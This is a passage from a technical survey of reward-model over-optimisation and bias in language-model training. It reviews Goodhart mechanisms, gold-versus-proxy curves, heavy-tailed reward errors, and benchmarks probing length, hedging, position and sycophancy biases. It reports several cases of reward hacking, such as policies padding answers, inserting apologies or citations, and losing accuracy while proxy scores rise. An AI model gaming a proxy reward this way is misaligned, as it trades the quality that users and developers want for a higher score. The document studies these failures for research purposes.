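*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimisation leaves the range in which score and quality are correlated. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length. If longer answers are always better in the training data, a reward model may score longer answers higher without limit, and the policy will then lengthen its answers past the point where that helps. This mechanism favours features that the policy can change a lot with little added divergence, such as length in text or speed in a robot arm. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between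 interpolation and extrapolation. A discount estimated from the training data will not correct an extremal error, because the data contains no examples from the region where the relationship changes.

In *causal* Goodhart, the feature correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) explains that changing the proxy may then fail to affect the goal. For example, informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to reward length, but lengthening an answer does not make it informative. Optimisation then selects by-products of good work, such as a confident tone or a list of references.

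The method of optimisation should matter here. Best-of-n picks among responses that the starting policy wrote, so a long response is still more likely than a short one to be informative. Reinforcement learning can change how the policy writes, and if the policy learns to pad its answers, longer responses are no longer more likely to be informative. Gao and colleagues expected causal Goodhart to look much like regressional Goodhart in their experiments.

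*Adversarial* Goodhart occurs when a policy actively manipulates the score. Optimisation then favours any feature the policy can find and exploit to fool the scorer, whether or not that feature ever correlated with quality. In 2022 Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this, and warned that their measurements might not carry over to models capable of it.

### The over-optimisation curves of 2022

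Few people had measured how true quality changes as optimisation pressure grows, because each measurement needs many human judgements. Gao and colleagues replaced the humans with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose score they treated as true quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90% of the pairs and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised GPT-3 policies against each proxy and recorded both the proxy and gold scores.

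The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two formulas fitted the gold score well:

best-of-n: R(d) = d (α − γ d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d (α − γ log d)

The starting policy has a gold score of zero, and α and γ are constants that depend on the proxy and the method. (The paper writes β for γ, but that β is unrelated to the penalty coefficient.) In best-of-n, quadrupling the divergence doubles d, which doubles the gain from the first term and quadruples the loss from the second. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2γ) and returns to zero at twice that distance. In reinforcement learning, the loss grows more slowly with d, and the gold score peaks at d = exp(α/γ − 1).

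Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and its prediction held when they then ran the experiment with up to 60,000. Their formula for reinforcement learning can't be right for very small changes, because its slope is infinite at the starting point. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores.

Larger proxies did better. For reinforcement learning, the same α fit reward models of every size, and only γ shrank as size increased, so the curves began alike but those for larger models peaked later and higher. More data also helped, but only beyond about 2,000 comparisons; with fewer, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Four passes through the same data did not change the gold score, whereas a single pass through four times as much data improved it substantially.

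Gao and colleagues found what they call weak evidence that reward models with the same loss on held-out pairs withstand optimisation about equally well, however they reached that loss. Tien and colleagues show that this can't be relied on in general, because some of their reward models had higher held-out accuracy than others but produced worse behaviour. An important difference is that Gao and colleagues trained all their reward models on the same kind of clean labels, while Tien and colleagues varied the noise and the inputs as well as the amount of data.

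Two other results were less expected. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. A KL penalty made training settle earlier, much as early stopping would, but didn't improve the gold score at a given divergence. Gao and colleagues suspected that this second result was sensitive to their settings.

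They interpret the curves through the four mechanisms. Selection on normally distributed noise would make the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy, but could not make it fall. They therefore attribute the fall, and most of the γ term, to extremal Goodhart. This reading is plausible, but the experiment measured how much the policies exploited the proxies without identifying the features involved. They mention very long answers only as a problem from other experiments. The design also leaves out any gap between what annotators choose and what people want. The gold and proxy models shared an architecture, so their errors may have been more alike than those of a reward model and a person.

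### What later work confirmed and revised

The rise and fall also occurs well beyond GPT-3. *CriticHack* cites work that found the same decline in diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), treats direct preference optimisation, which has no separate reward model, as another source of pressure to exploit what a proxy fails to measure. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) found that scorers that grade each step of a solution are also vulnerable to this problem.

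The idea that a given divergence causes a given amount of harm has held up less well. Gao and colleagues had already found that the same divergence causes different amounts of harm under best-of-n and reinforcement learning. They also calculated that retraining the reward model k times on fresh human judgements, while covering the same total distance d, would add γ · d · log k to the final gold score. This assumes that the constants stay the same in every round and that the distances from each round can be summed.

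Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, updated the reward model during training without new human labels. They fed the policy's hidden states into the reward model's scoring layers and retrained those layers at each step, using the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt as the chosen and rejected ones. With this method, policies moved further from their starting point than under a fixed reward model and still did better on automated benchmarks. For one policy based on Llama 3, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 went from 28.4% to 34.5%. These results show that a large divergence isn't always a sign of damage, but because there was no gold reward, they can't show whether true quality would have fallen with more training.

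### Error tails and the KL penalty

A KL penalty discourages a policy from favouring responses that were originally rare. Whether that is enough to protect true quality depends partly on how quickly the reward model's errors become rarer as they get larger. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the learned reward as U = V + X, where V is the true utility of a response and X is the reward model's error. The error has a *heavy tail* if the probability that it exceeds t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows, and a *light tail* otherwise.

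Suppose the starting policy's reward errors are heavy-tailed, with an error above t once in t² responses. An error above 1,000 then occurs once in a million responses, and such errors average 2,000. A new policy that produces them 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, raises the average reward by about 20 with a KL divergence of only about 0.08. Errors above a million average two million, so a policy that produces them once in 100,000 responses also raises the average reward by about 20, but its divergence is only about 0.00015. Because the error threshold can be raised without limit, some policies have an enormous average reward and almost no divergence. Their true utility barely differs from the starting policy's, because they behave as it does in nearly all of their responses.

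With a light tail this doesn't work. If the chance of an error above t is e^(−t), the same gain of 20 requires a divergence of about 20 at either distance. Large errors are so rare that making them common always requires a divergence about as large as the gain.

Kwa and colleagues prove the first result for any reward that depends only on the finished text and whose distribution under the starting policy has a heavy tail and a finite average. They assume nothing about how errors relate to quality. If true utility has a light tail, the reward's heavy tail comes from error, and some policies get arbitrarily high reward with utility no better than the starting policy's. They call this catastrophic Goodhart.

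The reassuring result requires much stronger assumptions. If V and X are independent and both have light tails, V has no upper limit, and the distribution of U is continuous, then the expected utility of the optimal policy grows without limit as β approaches zero. Independence means that a response's quality can't be used to predict the reward model's error on it. Kwa and colleagues say that this assumption seems not to hold in practice, and that obvious ways of weakening it are often not enough.

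In the three-response example, scores never exceed 3, so no tail is heavy, but true quality still falls almost to zero as β decreases. The reward model's error is 0 on A, 0.2 on B and 3 on C, so it is largest on a worthless response. Quality also has an upper limit, so the theorem doesn't apply. Light tails prevent a policy from gaining unlimited reward with almost no divergence, but they don't prevent ordinary over-optimisation.

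The heavy-tail theorem proves that bad policies with high reward and low divergence exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence would both grow during ordinary training, which could let true quality improve. They are more worried about training that holds divergence at a fixed target, which they expect to sacrifice quality to make rare exploits more extreme. A bounded reward rules out the catastrophic case.

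Two other papers address the question without assuming a particular training method. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which over-optimising a measure is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between measure and goal determines which form applies. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) builds on both sets of results and drops the assumption of independence.

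Kwa and colleagues investigated which kind of tail real reward models have by testing two open ones, built on language models of 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They used each reward model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and the larger one to score 16,000 texts from a chat model as well. The scores mostly looked close to a normal distribution, which has a light tail, although the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. A light tail in the score suggests a light tail in the error but doesn't prove it. Tests of two small reward models, published in 2024, are also weak evidence about the models developers use now.

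They also searched directly for token sequences that the larger model overrated. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but its log-probability under the chat model was about −1,340. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a divergence of 13.35 and an average score less than 0.03 higher. Response C in the example has a log-probability of −3.9, so a policy that always produced it would have a divergence of only 3.9. An exploit found by searching over tokens may therefore be irrelevant to training, while a milder one that the policy already sometimes writes can come to dominate its output.

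### Runs in which the exploited feature is known

Most studies of over-optimisation report that the scores diverged but don't identify the cause. Huang and colleagues do identify one in a case where a reward model had inadvertently learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy learned to exploit this pattern repeatedly, and training collapsed.

An apology takes a few words and fits almost any answer, so a policy can add one with little divergence. Huang and colleagues don't say how the reward model came to favour apologies, and they illustrate the case with a diagram instead of measurements, so we can't tell which kind of Goodhart effect was at work. Their one measurement compared the policy's hidden states on responses they had sorted by hand into exploits and normal answers. The average similarity was 0.67 between two exploits, 0.75 between two normal answers,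 and 0.45 between one of each. The policy's activations therefore differed between the two groups, but this isn't evidence that they encode exploitation as such, since responses with different content would also differ.

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on 16 kinds of yes-or-no legal problem. They wrote the reward by hand, as a weighted sum of the number of citations (weight 1.0), the number of legal terms (0.7) and the length of the response (0.3), after putting the three on a common scale. Correctness had no weight. Because the reward was not learned, the run shows what optimisation does with features whose weights are known, but not which features a reward model learns.

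Over the second half of training, the proxy averaged 1.02 while the true reward averaged 0.03. The true reward is 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none, so an average near zero can mean either that the model is guessing or that it isn't answering. The model was already close to guessing before training, when it answered 50% of the test questions correctly and 40% wrongly, for a true reward of 0.10. Other measurements show the change more clearly.

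| Measured on 320 test questions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Responses with an answer in the required form | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Average length in words | 107 | 193 |
| Average number of citations | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Average number of legal terms | 0.09 | 1.08 |

Nearly all of the lost accuracy came from missing answers. The model was prompted to give its answer at the end of each response, and responses were limited to 256 tokens. The proxy kept rising with length up to about 308 words, which is more than the limit allowed, so the policy learned to write responses close to the limit. They averaged 250 tokens in the second half of training, and many would have been cut off before the answer. Sahoo and Shenk can't yet separate the effect of truncation from a learned tendency not to answer, and suggest testing the trained model with a higher limit.

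Length had the smallest weight of the three features but changed the most relative to its normal variation. By the published weights, the extra words account for only about 0.4 of the roughly 2.2 points that the proxy gained during training, so most of the gain must have come from citations and legal terms. But length probably caused most of the harm, because the extra words used up the space for the answer. A feature's weight in the score is therefore a poor guide to the harm from exploiting it, which also depends on what the feature displaces.

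Accuracy began falling at the first checkpoints, dropping from 50% at step 15 to 33% at step 45, without the initial improvement that Gao and colleagues saw. A learned reward usually contains some information about quality, so a policy can improve before it starts exploiting the reward's errors, but this proxy contained no such information. The experiment used one model, one random seed and one set of weights, so the effect sizes may differ in other setups.

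Sahoo and Shenk also built a score to detect responses that merely looked expert. It too depended mostly on length, and it rose from 0.84 to 0.98 out of 1. By the end of training, almost every response scored near the maximum, so the score could no longer separate the few correct answers from the rest.

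## Behavioural tests of trained reward models

The legal reward in Sahoo and Shenk's experiment had three weights, all known. A trained reward model has millions or billions, and no single weight represents a property such as length. Behavioural tests therefore examine the model's scores rather than its weights. A researcher changes one property of a response, holds the rest fixed and compares the two scores. Both responses answer the same prompt, so the arbitrary constant in the score cancels out.

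In one example from *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), an open reward model scored three one-sentence explanations of Schrödinger's cat. The first correctly says that the cat illustrates quantum superposition, and scored 4.48. The second wrongly says "entanglement" instead, and scored 4.47. The third keeps the error, adds seven words about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics, and scored 4.66. The error therefore lowered the score by 0.01, and the extra words raised it by 0.19. With β at 0.04, the optimal policy would multiply the odds of the long, wrong explanation against the correct one by about 90.

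Each reward model has its own scale, so score differences can't be compared directly between models. Researchers therefore usually pair each version of a correct response with an incorrect one and measure accuracy as how often the correct one scores higher. A score difference between versions changes the accuracy only when it is large enough to reverse the order of a pair.

### How RM-Bench separates style from substance

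Many earlier benchmarks took the better response from a strong language model and the worse one from a weak model, so a reward model could do well by recognising the strong model's style. Liu and colleagues had the same model, GPT-4o, write both responses in most of their pairs. For mathematics and code, they sampled several answers and used known solutions or automatic tests to find a right one and a wrong one. For factual questions, they prompted GPT-4o to insert errors into a correct answer, and human annotators checked both versions. The main exception to using GPT-4o for both responses is a set of dangerous requests, for which an uncensored Llama model wrote the harmful responses.

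GPT-4o tends to write long answers with Markdown formatting, such as headings and bold text. Liu and colleagues had it strip the formatting to make a plain version, then summarise that into a concise one. Each prompt therefore has three correct and three incorrect responses, which give nine comparisons. The correct response has the richer style (longer, formatted, or both) in the *easy* split, and the incorrect response does in the *hard* split. In the *normal* split, the styles match.

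The easy and hard splits contain the same answers with the styles swapped, so a reward model that ignored style would do equally well on both. As a rough model, suppose the correct response's lead on substance is normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation 1, and the richer style adds s to the score. Accuracy is then Φ(m + s) on the easy split, Φ(m) on the normal split and Φ(m − s) on the hard split, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. In this model, accuracy on the hard split is below 50% exactly when the style bonus s is larger than the average lead m.

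Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) measured three open reward models this way in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, and Wang and colleagues measured one they had trained from Gemma 2 9B.

| Reward model | Parameters | Easy | Normal | Hard | Easy minus hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM | 2 billion | 86.7% | 71.5% | 45.7% | 41.0 |
| FsfairX | 7 billion | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% | 38.6 |
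| Wang and colleagues' baseline | 9 billion | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 45.2 |
| INF-ORM | 70 billion | 92.8% | 79.7% | 52.4% | 40.4 |

For Wang and colleagues' baseline, the rough model puts m at about 0.54 and s between 0.6 and 0.7, so a step up in style counted for slightly more than being right. The largest reward model in the table was the best at judging substance, but its gap was about the same as the smallest model's. Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models in 2024, and a leading one, Skywork-Reward, reached only 46.6% when style favoured the wrong answer.

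This reliance on style does not show up in average accuracy. Shinoda and colleagues also applied a correction that estimates how the score depends on length and subtracts the estimate. For FsfairX, the correction lowered accuracy on the easy split from 88.4% to 59.6% and raised it on the hard split from 49.8% to 80.1%, while overall accuracy stayed at 71.3%. Judged by the gap between the two splits, the corrected reward model relied on style about half as strongly as before, but in the opposite direction.

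Editing the responses also reveals effects that sorting existing data can miss. Shinoda and colleagues split RewardBench, an older benchmark, by whether the preferred response was the longer one. FsfairX scored 95.1% when the preferred response was longer and 77.9% when it wasn't. GRM scored 89.9% and 89.3%, so length appeared to make no difference to it, but it had a gap of 41 points on RM-Bench. The preferred and rejected responses in RewardBench differ in many ways, so a model that prefers a certain style can still score well when the difference in substance is easy to judge. RM-Bench also varies formatting, and a split by length may not detect the effect of that.

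The style edits change length much more for factual questions than for code. The correct factual answer averages 40 tokens when concise and 351 when plain and detailed, while the averages for code are 503 and 628. Summarising a long answer also removes information, so a detailed factual answer with one inserted error may contain more true statements than a correct summary. Preferring the detailed answer isn't obviously a mistake. The hard split is easier to defend for code, where the longer program fails its tests.

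The evidence is mixed on how well RM-Bench predicts the outcome of training. Liu and colleagues report a strong correlation between RM-Bench scores and the performance of policies trained with PPO. Shinoda and colleagues used reward models to label data for DPO and found no correlation between the models' average accuracy and the quality of the resulting policies. INF-ORM was the most accurate reward model on both benchmarks, but its labels often produced worse policies than labels from smaller models with a bias correction.

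### Five reward models, five properties

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested the same five reward models for several properties. One, from 2023, is built on DeBERTa, a language model that predates chatbots. Three are from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, and one is from the Allen Institute for AI. Developers trained the four newer models on data curated to remove the preference for long answers. Wang and colleagues describe the Skywork series, which used 26 million selected pairs, as the state of the art in robustness to length and formatting on RM-Bench.

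| Reward model | Accuracy, concise correct answer | Accuracy, verbose correct answer | Accuracy lost to hedging (points) | Agreement with a user's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 | 63% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 | 43% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 | 24% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 | 31% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 | 58% |

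**Length.** Fein and colleagues had a language model solve grade-school mathematics problems 100 times each, then picked one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem. They also had the model rewrite the correct solution at greater length. The correct solutions averaged 171 words before the rewrite and 477 after it, while the incorrect ones averaged 184. The DeBERTa reward model did no better than chance on the original solutions but usually preferred the correct one after the rewrite, so it was rewarding the extra words rather than the correct answer. The newer reward models preferred the correct solution less often after it was lengthened. AllenAI-Llama-8B preferred it in 81% of cases before the rewrite and 56% after.

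Fein and colleagues interpret this as overcorrection by the developers. But the rewriting prompt asked for more explanation, more detailed steps and additional context, so the edit changed more than length. An 8-billion-parameter model may also add confusing or mistaken remarks when it pads a finished solution, and those would justify a lower score. The result shows that these reward models penalise this kind of verbose rewrite, but not necessarily length itself.

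Other measurements from the same reward models support that caution. On RewardBench 2, the newer models' scores rose with length, with rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.47, compared with 0.61 for DeBERTa. These correlations pool answers to different prompts, and answers to prompts that call for length may also tend to score highly. Best-of-n sampling compares only answers to the same prompt. The newer models' correlation between score and length averaged between −0.06 and 0.13 among 64 answers to each of a set of open-ended prompts, and was within 0.03 of zero on mathematics problems. The same reward model can seem to favour, ignore or penalise length, depending on how the test varies length. The correlation within a prompt is the most relevant to a policy, because the policy can't choose its prompts.

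**Hedging.** This edit replaced "The answer is" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" and left the rest of the answer unchanged. Fein and colleagues accept that a reward model should score a direct correct answer above a hedged correct one. They object when it scores a hedged correct answer below a direct wrong one, or scores a wrong answer higher for sounding sure. Across four sets of questions, hedging the correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. On multiple-choice mathematics, Skywork-Llama-8B scored a hedged correct answer above a direct wrong one only 26.5% of the time.

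On questions where Skywork-Llama-8B scored a wrong answer above the correct one, it still scored the direct version of the correct answer above the hedged version in 87–100% of cases, depending on the dataset. Penalising hedging might be reasonable when the model can identify the correct answer, but here it had scored that answer below a wrong one, so an expression of doubt should have raised the score. The newer models lost two to three times as much accuracy to hedging as DeBERTa did, so progress on other measures had not removed this bias.

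**Position.** In one version of the position test, the question listed four possible answers in a sentence and the response was just the correct one. Fein and colleagues then moved the correct option from first to last in the list. This is the cleanest of their edits because the response stays the same word for word, so its quality can't explain a change in score. Accuracy changed by up to 37 points for DeBERTa and 24 points for Skywork-Llama-8B, both on mathematics. Skywork-Llama-8B's accuracy changed by only 2 to 3 points on two general-knowledge datasets, and not at all on a fourth, mixed set of tasks. In the multiple-choice version, DeBERTa favoured the last option, while the other models favoured the first over the last.

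**Agreement with the user.** Fein and colleagues added a user's suggested answer to the prompt. They used only questions that the reward model had answered correctly without a suggestion, so that following a wrong suggestion could not be explained as reasonable deference. The reward models preferred the user's answer in 24–63% of cases when it was wrong, and in 60% (DeBERTa) to 99.6% (AllenAI-Llama-8B) of cases when it was right.

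DeBERTa agreed about equally often with right and wrong suggestions. However, the questions were selected so that every reward model started at 100% on its own set, which meant that disturbing the prompt could lower its accuracy but not raise it. This probably explains why even a correct suggestion could make DeBERTa do worse. A control that added an irrelevant remark of the same length would show how much of the effect comes from the user's opinion.

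**Similarity to a model's style.** Fein and colleagues could not edit this property directly, so they measured its correlation with reward. For 4,800 responses by 24 language models, they calculated how probable each response was under one of ten open language models, compared with the median of the other nine. A high value means the text is unusually typical of that model. The average size of the correlation was only about 0.1, but for single models it reached 0.37, which corresponds to about 14% of the variation in reward rankings.

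All five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They did not simply favour the language models they were built from. Skywork-Qwen-8B's scores, for example, correlated at 0.06 with the style of its own base model and at 0.17 with that of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the edits, because responses typical of a particular model may also be better. But quality alone would not easily explain why resemblance to Gemma-2-9b-it's text correlated at −0.23 with DeBERTa's scores and at 0.05 with Skywork-Llama-8B's.

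Deleting a single direction from the activations reduced the effects of length, hedging and position in many cases, but didn't work well for user agreement. Fein and colleagues expect it to work poorly for model style too. The five properties therefore probably differ in how the network encodes them as well as in how much they affect the score.

### From a mild imbalance to a strong correlation

Wang and colleagues argue that training amplifies the mild imbalance in open preference datasets, where the longer response wins 56–63% of pairs. In 2023, Singhal and colleagues trained ordinary reward models on three such datasets and found correlations between length and score of 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67.

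A percentage and a correlation are hard to compare directly. If length and score followed a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, the longer of two random responses would score higher with probability

1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π.

Correlations of 0.55 to 0.72 then correspond to about 69–76%, compared with 56–63% in the data. The comparison is rough because the correlations cover responses to different prompts, whereas each preference pair concerns a single prompt.

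Some amplification occurs even when the reward model fits the data perfectly. The length-only score from the earlier example correctly predicts a 60% chance that the longer response is preferred, but it does this by scoring the longer response higher in every pair.

Singhal and colleagues tested whether the imbalance was the only cause by balancing the training data, so that longer and shorter responses won equally often for each size of length difference. On WebGPT, the question-answering dataset, the correlation fell from 0.72 to −0.13. Accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, so the ordinary reward model had apparently learned little besides length. On the technical questions, the correlation fell from 0.55 to −0.09 and accuracy from 70% to 61.9%.

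On the third dataset, dialogues with automatically generated preferences, balancing reduced the correlation between score and length only from 0.67 to 0.62, so the imbalance was not the main source there. One possible explanation is Moya and colleagues' correlation leakage, in which length gains weight because it accompanies an intended feature. The reward model may also have relied on something else that long responses tend to have. The correlation is consistent with either explanation.

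### When length is a legitimate signal

Singhal and colleagues also trained policies with a reward that depended only on how close a response came to a target length, keeping the usual KL penalty. This helps separate the effect of length from that of the information it can bring. On WebGPT, automated judges preferred the length-trained policy to the starting policy in 56% of comparisons, compared with 58% for a policy trained on the learned reward. On the dialogues, the figures were 64% for the length reward and 63% for the learned reward.

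The judges do not seem to have chosen responses for length alone. When Singhal and colleagues sampled eight responses from the starting policy and picked the longest, it won only 48% of comparisons on WebGPT. Those responses averaged 141 tokens, while the length-trained policy did better with an average of 118. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty kept the policy away from repetition, so it had to write more descriptively to reach the target length. Without the penalty, the length-trained policy's win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on the dialogues.

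Length thus appears to have been useful in this experiment when the extra words added content. The judges were language models and may have been biased towards length, as Singhal and colleagues acknowledge, but the comparison with the longest of eight makes it unlikely that this bias explains the whole result.

Fein and colleagues require only that length should not decide between a correct answer and an incorrect one. A reward model can meet this standard without being neutral about length in general. The standard works for mathematics, where a solution can be complete in a few lines and the result can be checked. It is harder to apply to a request for advice or an essay, where a longer response covers more and no answer key exists. A fair test for such tasks would have to add words without adding information, and someone would have to judge whether the edit had succeeded.

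### Scoring every possible one-word answer

Each of these tests examined a property that researchers already suspected of affecting the reward. Tests of length, hedging, position and agreement would not have found the reward for apologies that made Huang and colleagues' training run collapse. Testing properties separately can also miss an effect that appears only when several occur together. Twenty properties that a response either has or lacks form more than a million combinations, too many to construct by hand.

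In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in a reward model's vocabulary as the complete answer. This method, which they call exhaustive token search, meant they did not have to choose what to vary in the response. A vocabulary contains about 128,000 tokens for Llama 3 and 256,000 for Gemma, including word fragments, emoji and pieces of code. Sorting the scores gives the best and worst possible one-token answers, with no risk that sampling has missed them.

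Christian and colleagues applied the method to ten leading open reward models and found large differences between models trained for similar purposes. The models also overrated frequent tokens. In longer sequences found by an optimisation procedure, they systematically gave low scores to references to groups such as Black people, Jews and homosexuals. Christian and colleagues suggest that this may be a side effect of training against harmful text, in which such words often appear. Researchers designing ordinary edits might never have thought to test for this bias.

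The search is exhaustive only for single-token answers to the chosen prompt. Gemma's vocabulary allows about 65 billion two-token answers. Most policy responses are much longer than one token, so the best answer to this prompt is weak evidence by itself of which features a policy would exploit in ordinary use.

### Values inherited from pretraining

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that the base model (the language model from which developers build a reward model) accounted for over a quarter of the variance in token rankings between reward models in the earlier data. Of two reward models that the same developer trained on the same preference data, the one built on Gemma ranked variations of "Love" highest, while the one built on Llama ranked variations of "Freedom" highest.

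To measure this more systematically, they used a dictionary that psychologists compiled for two broad kinds of value. *Agency* covers individual goals, with words such as "success" and "capability". *Communion* covers relationships, with words such as "love" and "friends". They scored these words, instead of the whole vocabulary, as answers to 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. Six of the ten reward models were based on Llama and four on Gemma.

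For the question about the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma-based models did. Both differences reversed for the question about the worst thing, whereas a reward model that merely overrated certain words would rank them high for both questions. In a second dictionary, the difference for words about care also reversed, but the differences for words about authority, loyalty and sanctity did not, so those may not reflect values.

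The effect sizes (Cohen's d) were between 0.40 and 0.43, so the averages differed by about 0.4 standard deviations. If the rankings followed normal distributions, a random result from the group with the higher average would exceed one from the other group about 61% of the time. Both groups of models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens, but the gap was smaller for the Llama-based models, which averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words, than for the Gemma-based models, which averaged five and none.

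Three of the four Gemma-based models had 27 billion parameters, while the Llama-based ones had between 3 and 8 billion, so size could explain part of the difference. Christian and colleagues therefore calculated the probabilities that a small Gemma language model and a small Llama language model gave to the dictionary's nouns as answers. The same pattern appeared both in the versions trained to follow instructions and in those that had only gone through pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. The difference therefore existed before reward-model training.

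They also compared language models by treating one as the result of optimising the other. As in DPO, the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities serves as an implicit reward, in this case the one that would turn the first model into the second. Tokens that neither model would ever produce can dominate this ratio, so they weighted it by the average of the two probabilities:

½(p + q) · (log q − log p).

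Here p and q are the probabilities of a token under the first and second model. For a change from Gemma 2 2B to Llama 3.2 3B, "Freedom" had the highest score and "Love" had the lowest apart from a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 comparisons between Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models. The models ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap mostly grew with size. Although this result comes from a single prompt, it makes a size difference between the reward models an unlikely explanation.

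In the most direct test, Christian and colleagues trained new reward models from Llama and Gemma with the same data and settings. They used about 77,000 pairs from one source, and between 13,000 and 106,000 from another. In the run with 77,000 pairs, the gap between the Llama-based and Gemma-based models was widest at the start, narrowed over the first third of training and then stopped closing. The source of the data made little difference, but more data narrowed the gap further, and roughly 100,000 pairs largely removed it.

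That the gap persists is consistent with the earlier account of how training determines which features a model relies on. Ordinary preference pairs probably contain little information about whether love is better than freedom, so many rankings of these words fit the pairs equally well, and training leaves much of the initial ranking in place. More pairs constrain the ranking further, either directly or by changing the representations that the words share with other text.

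The 100,000-pair figure isn't a general threshold. In an exploratory run, Christian and colleagues trained a reward model from Qwen2.5-3B, which favoured communion even more than Gemma did, and the gap between it and the Llama-based model remained with 106,000 pairs. A gap also remained between two existing reward models trained on more than 630,000 pairs. Their developers had deliberately preserved the language model's ability to generate text while training it to score responses, which may also have preserved its initial preferences. The effect of the base model can therefore depend on the training method as well as the amount of preference data.

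## Finding the features in preference data and inside reward models

Behavioural tests depend on the edits and prompts that researchers choose, while other methods propose features without a predefined list. Some compare the chosen and rejected responses in preference data, which developers can do before they train anything. Others decompose the activations of a trained reward model. Most of them now use sparse autoencoders and produce a list of features with short English labels. Each label is a hypothesis about what affects the score.

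### What separates chosen from rejected responses

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, distinguish measurable preferences from expressed ones. A dataset can measure a preference for a property only if paired responses differ in that property. If both responses always use headings, the labels can't show whether annotators like headings. An expressed preference is a measurable one that predicts which response annotators chose.

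The researchers first convert both responses with an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. They then subtract one list from the other and train a sparse autoencoder on the differences. The autoencoder rewrites each difference as a sum of about four of its 32 features. A feature's value is positive when the first response has more of it and negative when the second does.

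Next, a language model reads five pairs with large values of a feature and describes what distinguishes the responses, for example "uses emojis". A second language model then reads 300 other pairs and judges, from the description alone, which response has more of the feature. The description's *fidelity* is the correlation between these judgements and the feature's actual values. The researchers keep the best of five descriptions and drop the feature if that description's fidelity is not statistically significant.

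The last step is a logistic regression for each feature:

P(first response preferred) = σ( α + βz + γℓ ).

Here z is the feature's value and ℓ is the difference in word count, so β measures how strongly the feature predicts the choice among pairs with the same difference in length. Movva and colleagues converted β into a change in win rate and applied the method to seven datasets, including HH-RLHF (dialogues that Anthropic collected to train helpful and harmless assistants), LMArena (votes from a public site that compares chatbots) and Community Alignment (conversations about values).

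| Dataset | Property of the response | Change in win rate (points) | How often it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 | 9% |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 | 45% |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 | 13% |
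| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 | 10% |

Preferences about refusals differ between datasets. HH-RLHF annotators preferred responses that refused violent or illegal requests, while LMArena users voted against refusals more strongly than against anything else. When Movva and colleagues read the LMArena pairs with the largest values, they found that users had preferred responses that often contained unsafe material to correct refusals of toxic requests. Developers commonly mix datasets, so a single reward model may learn from both patterns.

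The sustainability result shows how a label can mislead. The examples suggest that annotators rejected responses that raised sustainability because the prompts had nothing to do with it. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, since three quarters of the Community Alignment annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. The regression gives the same negative β either way. A reward model trained on these pairs could learn to penalise irrelevance, or to penalise sustainability even in answers to questions about the environment.

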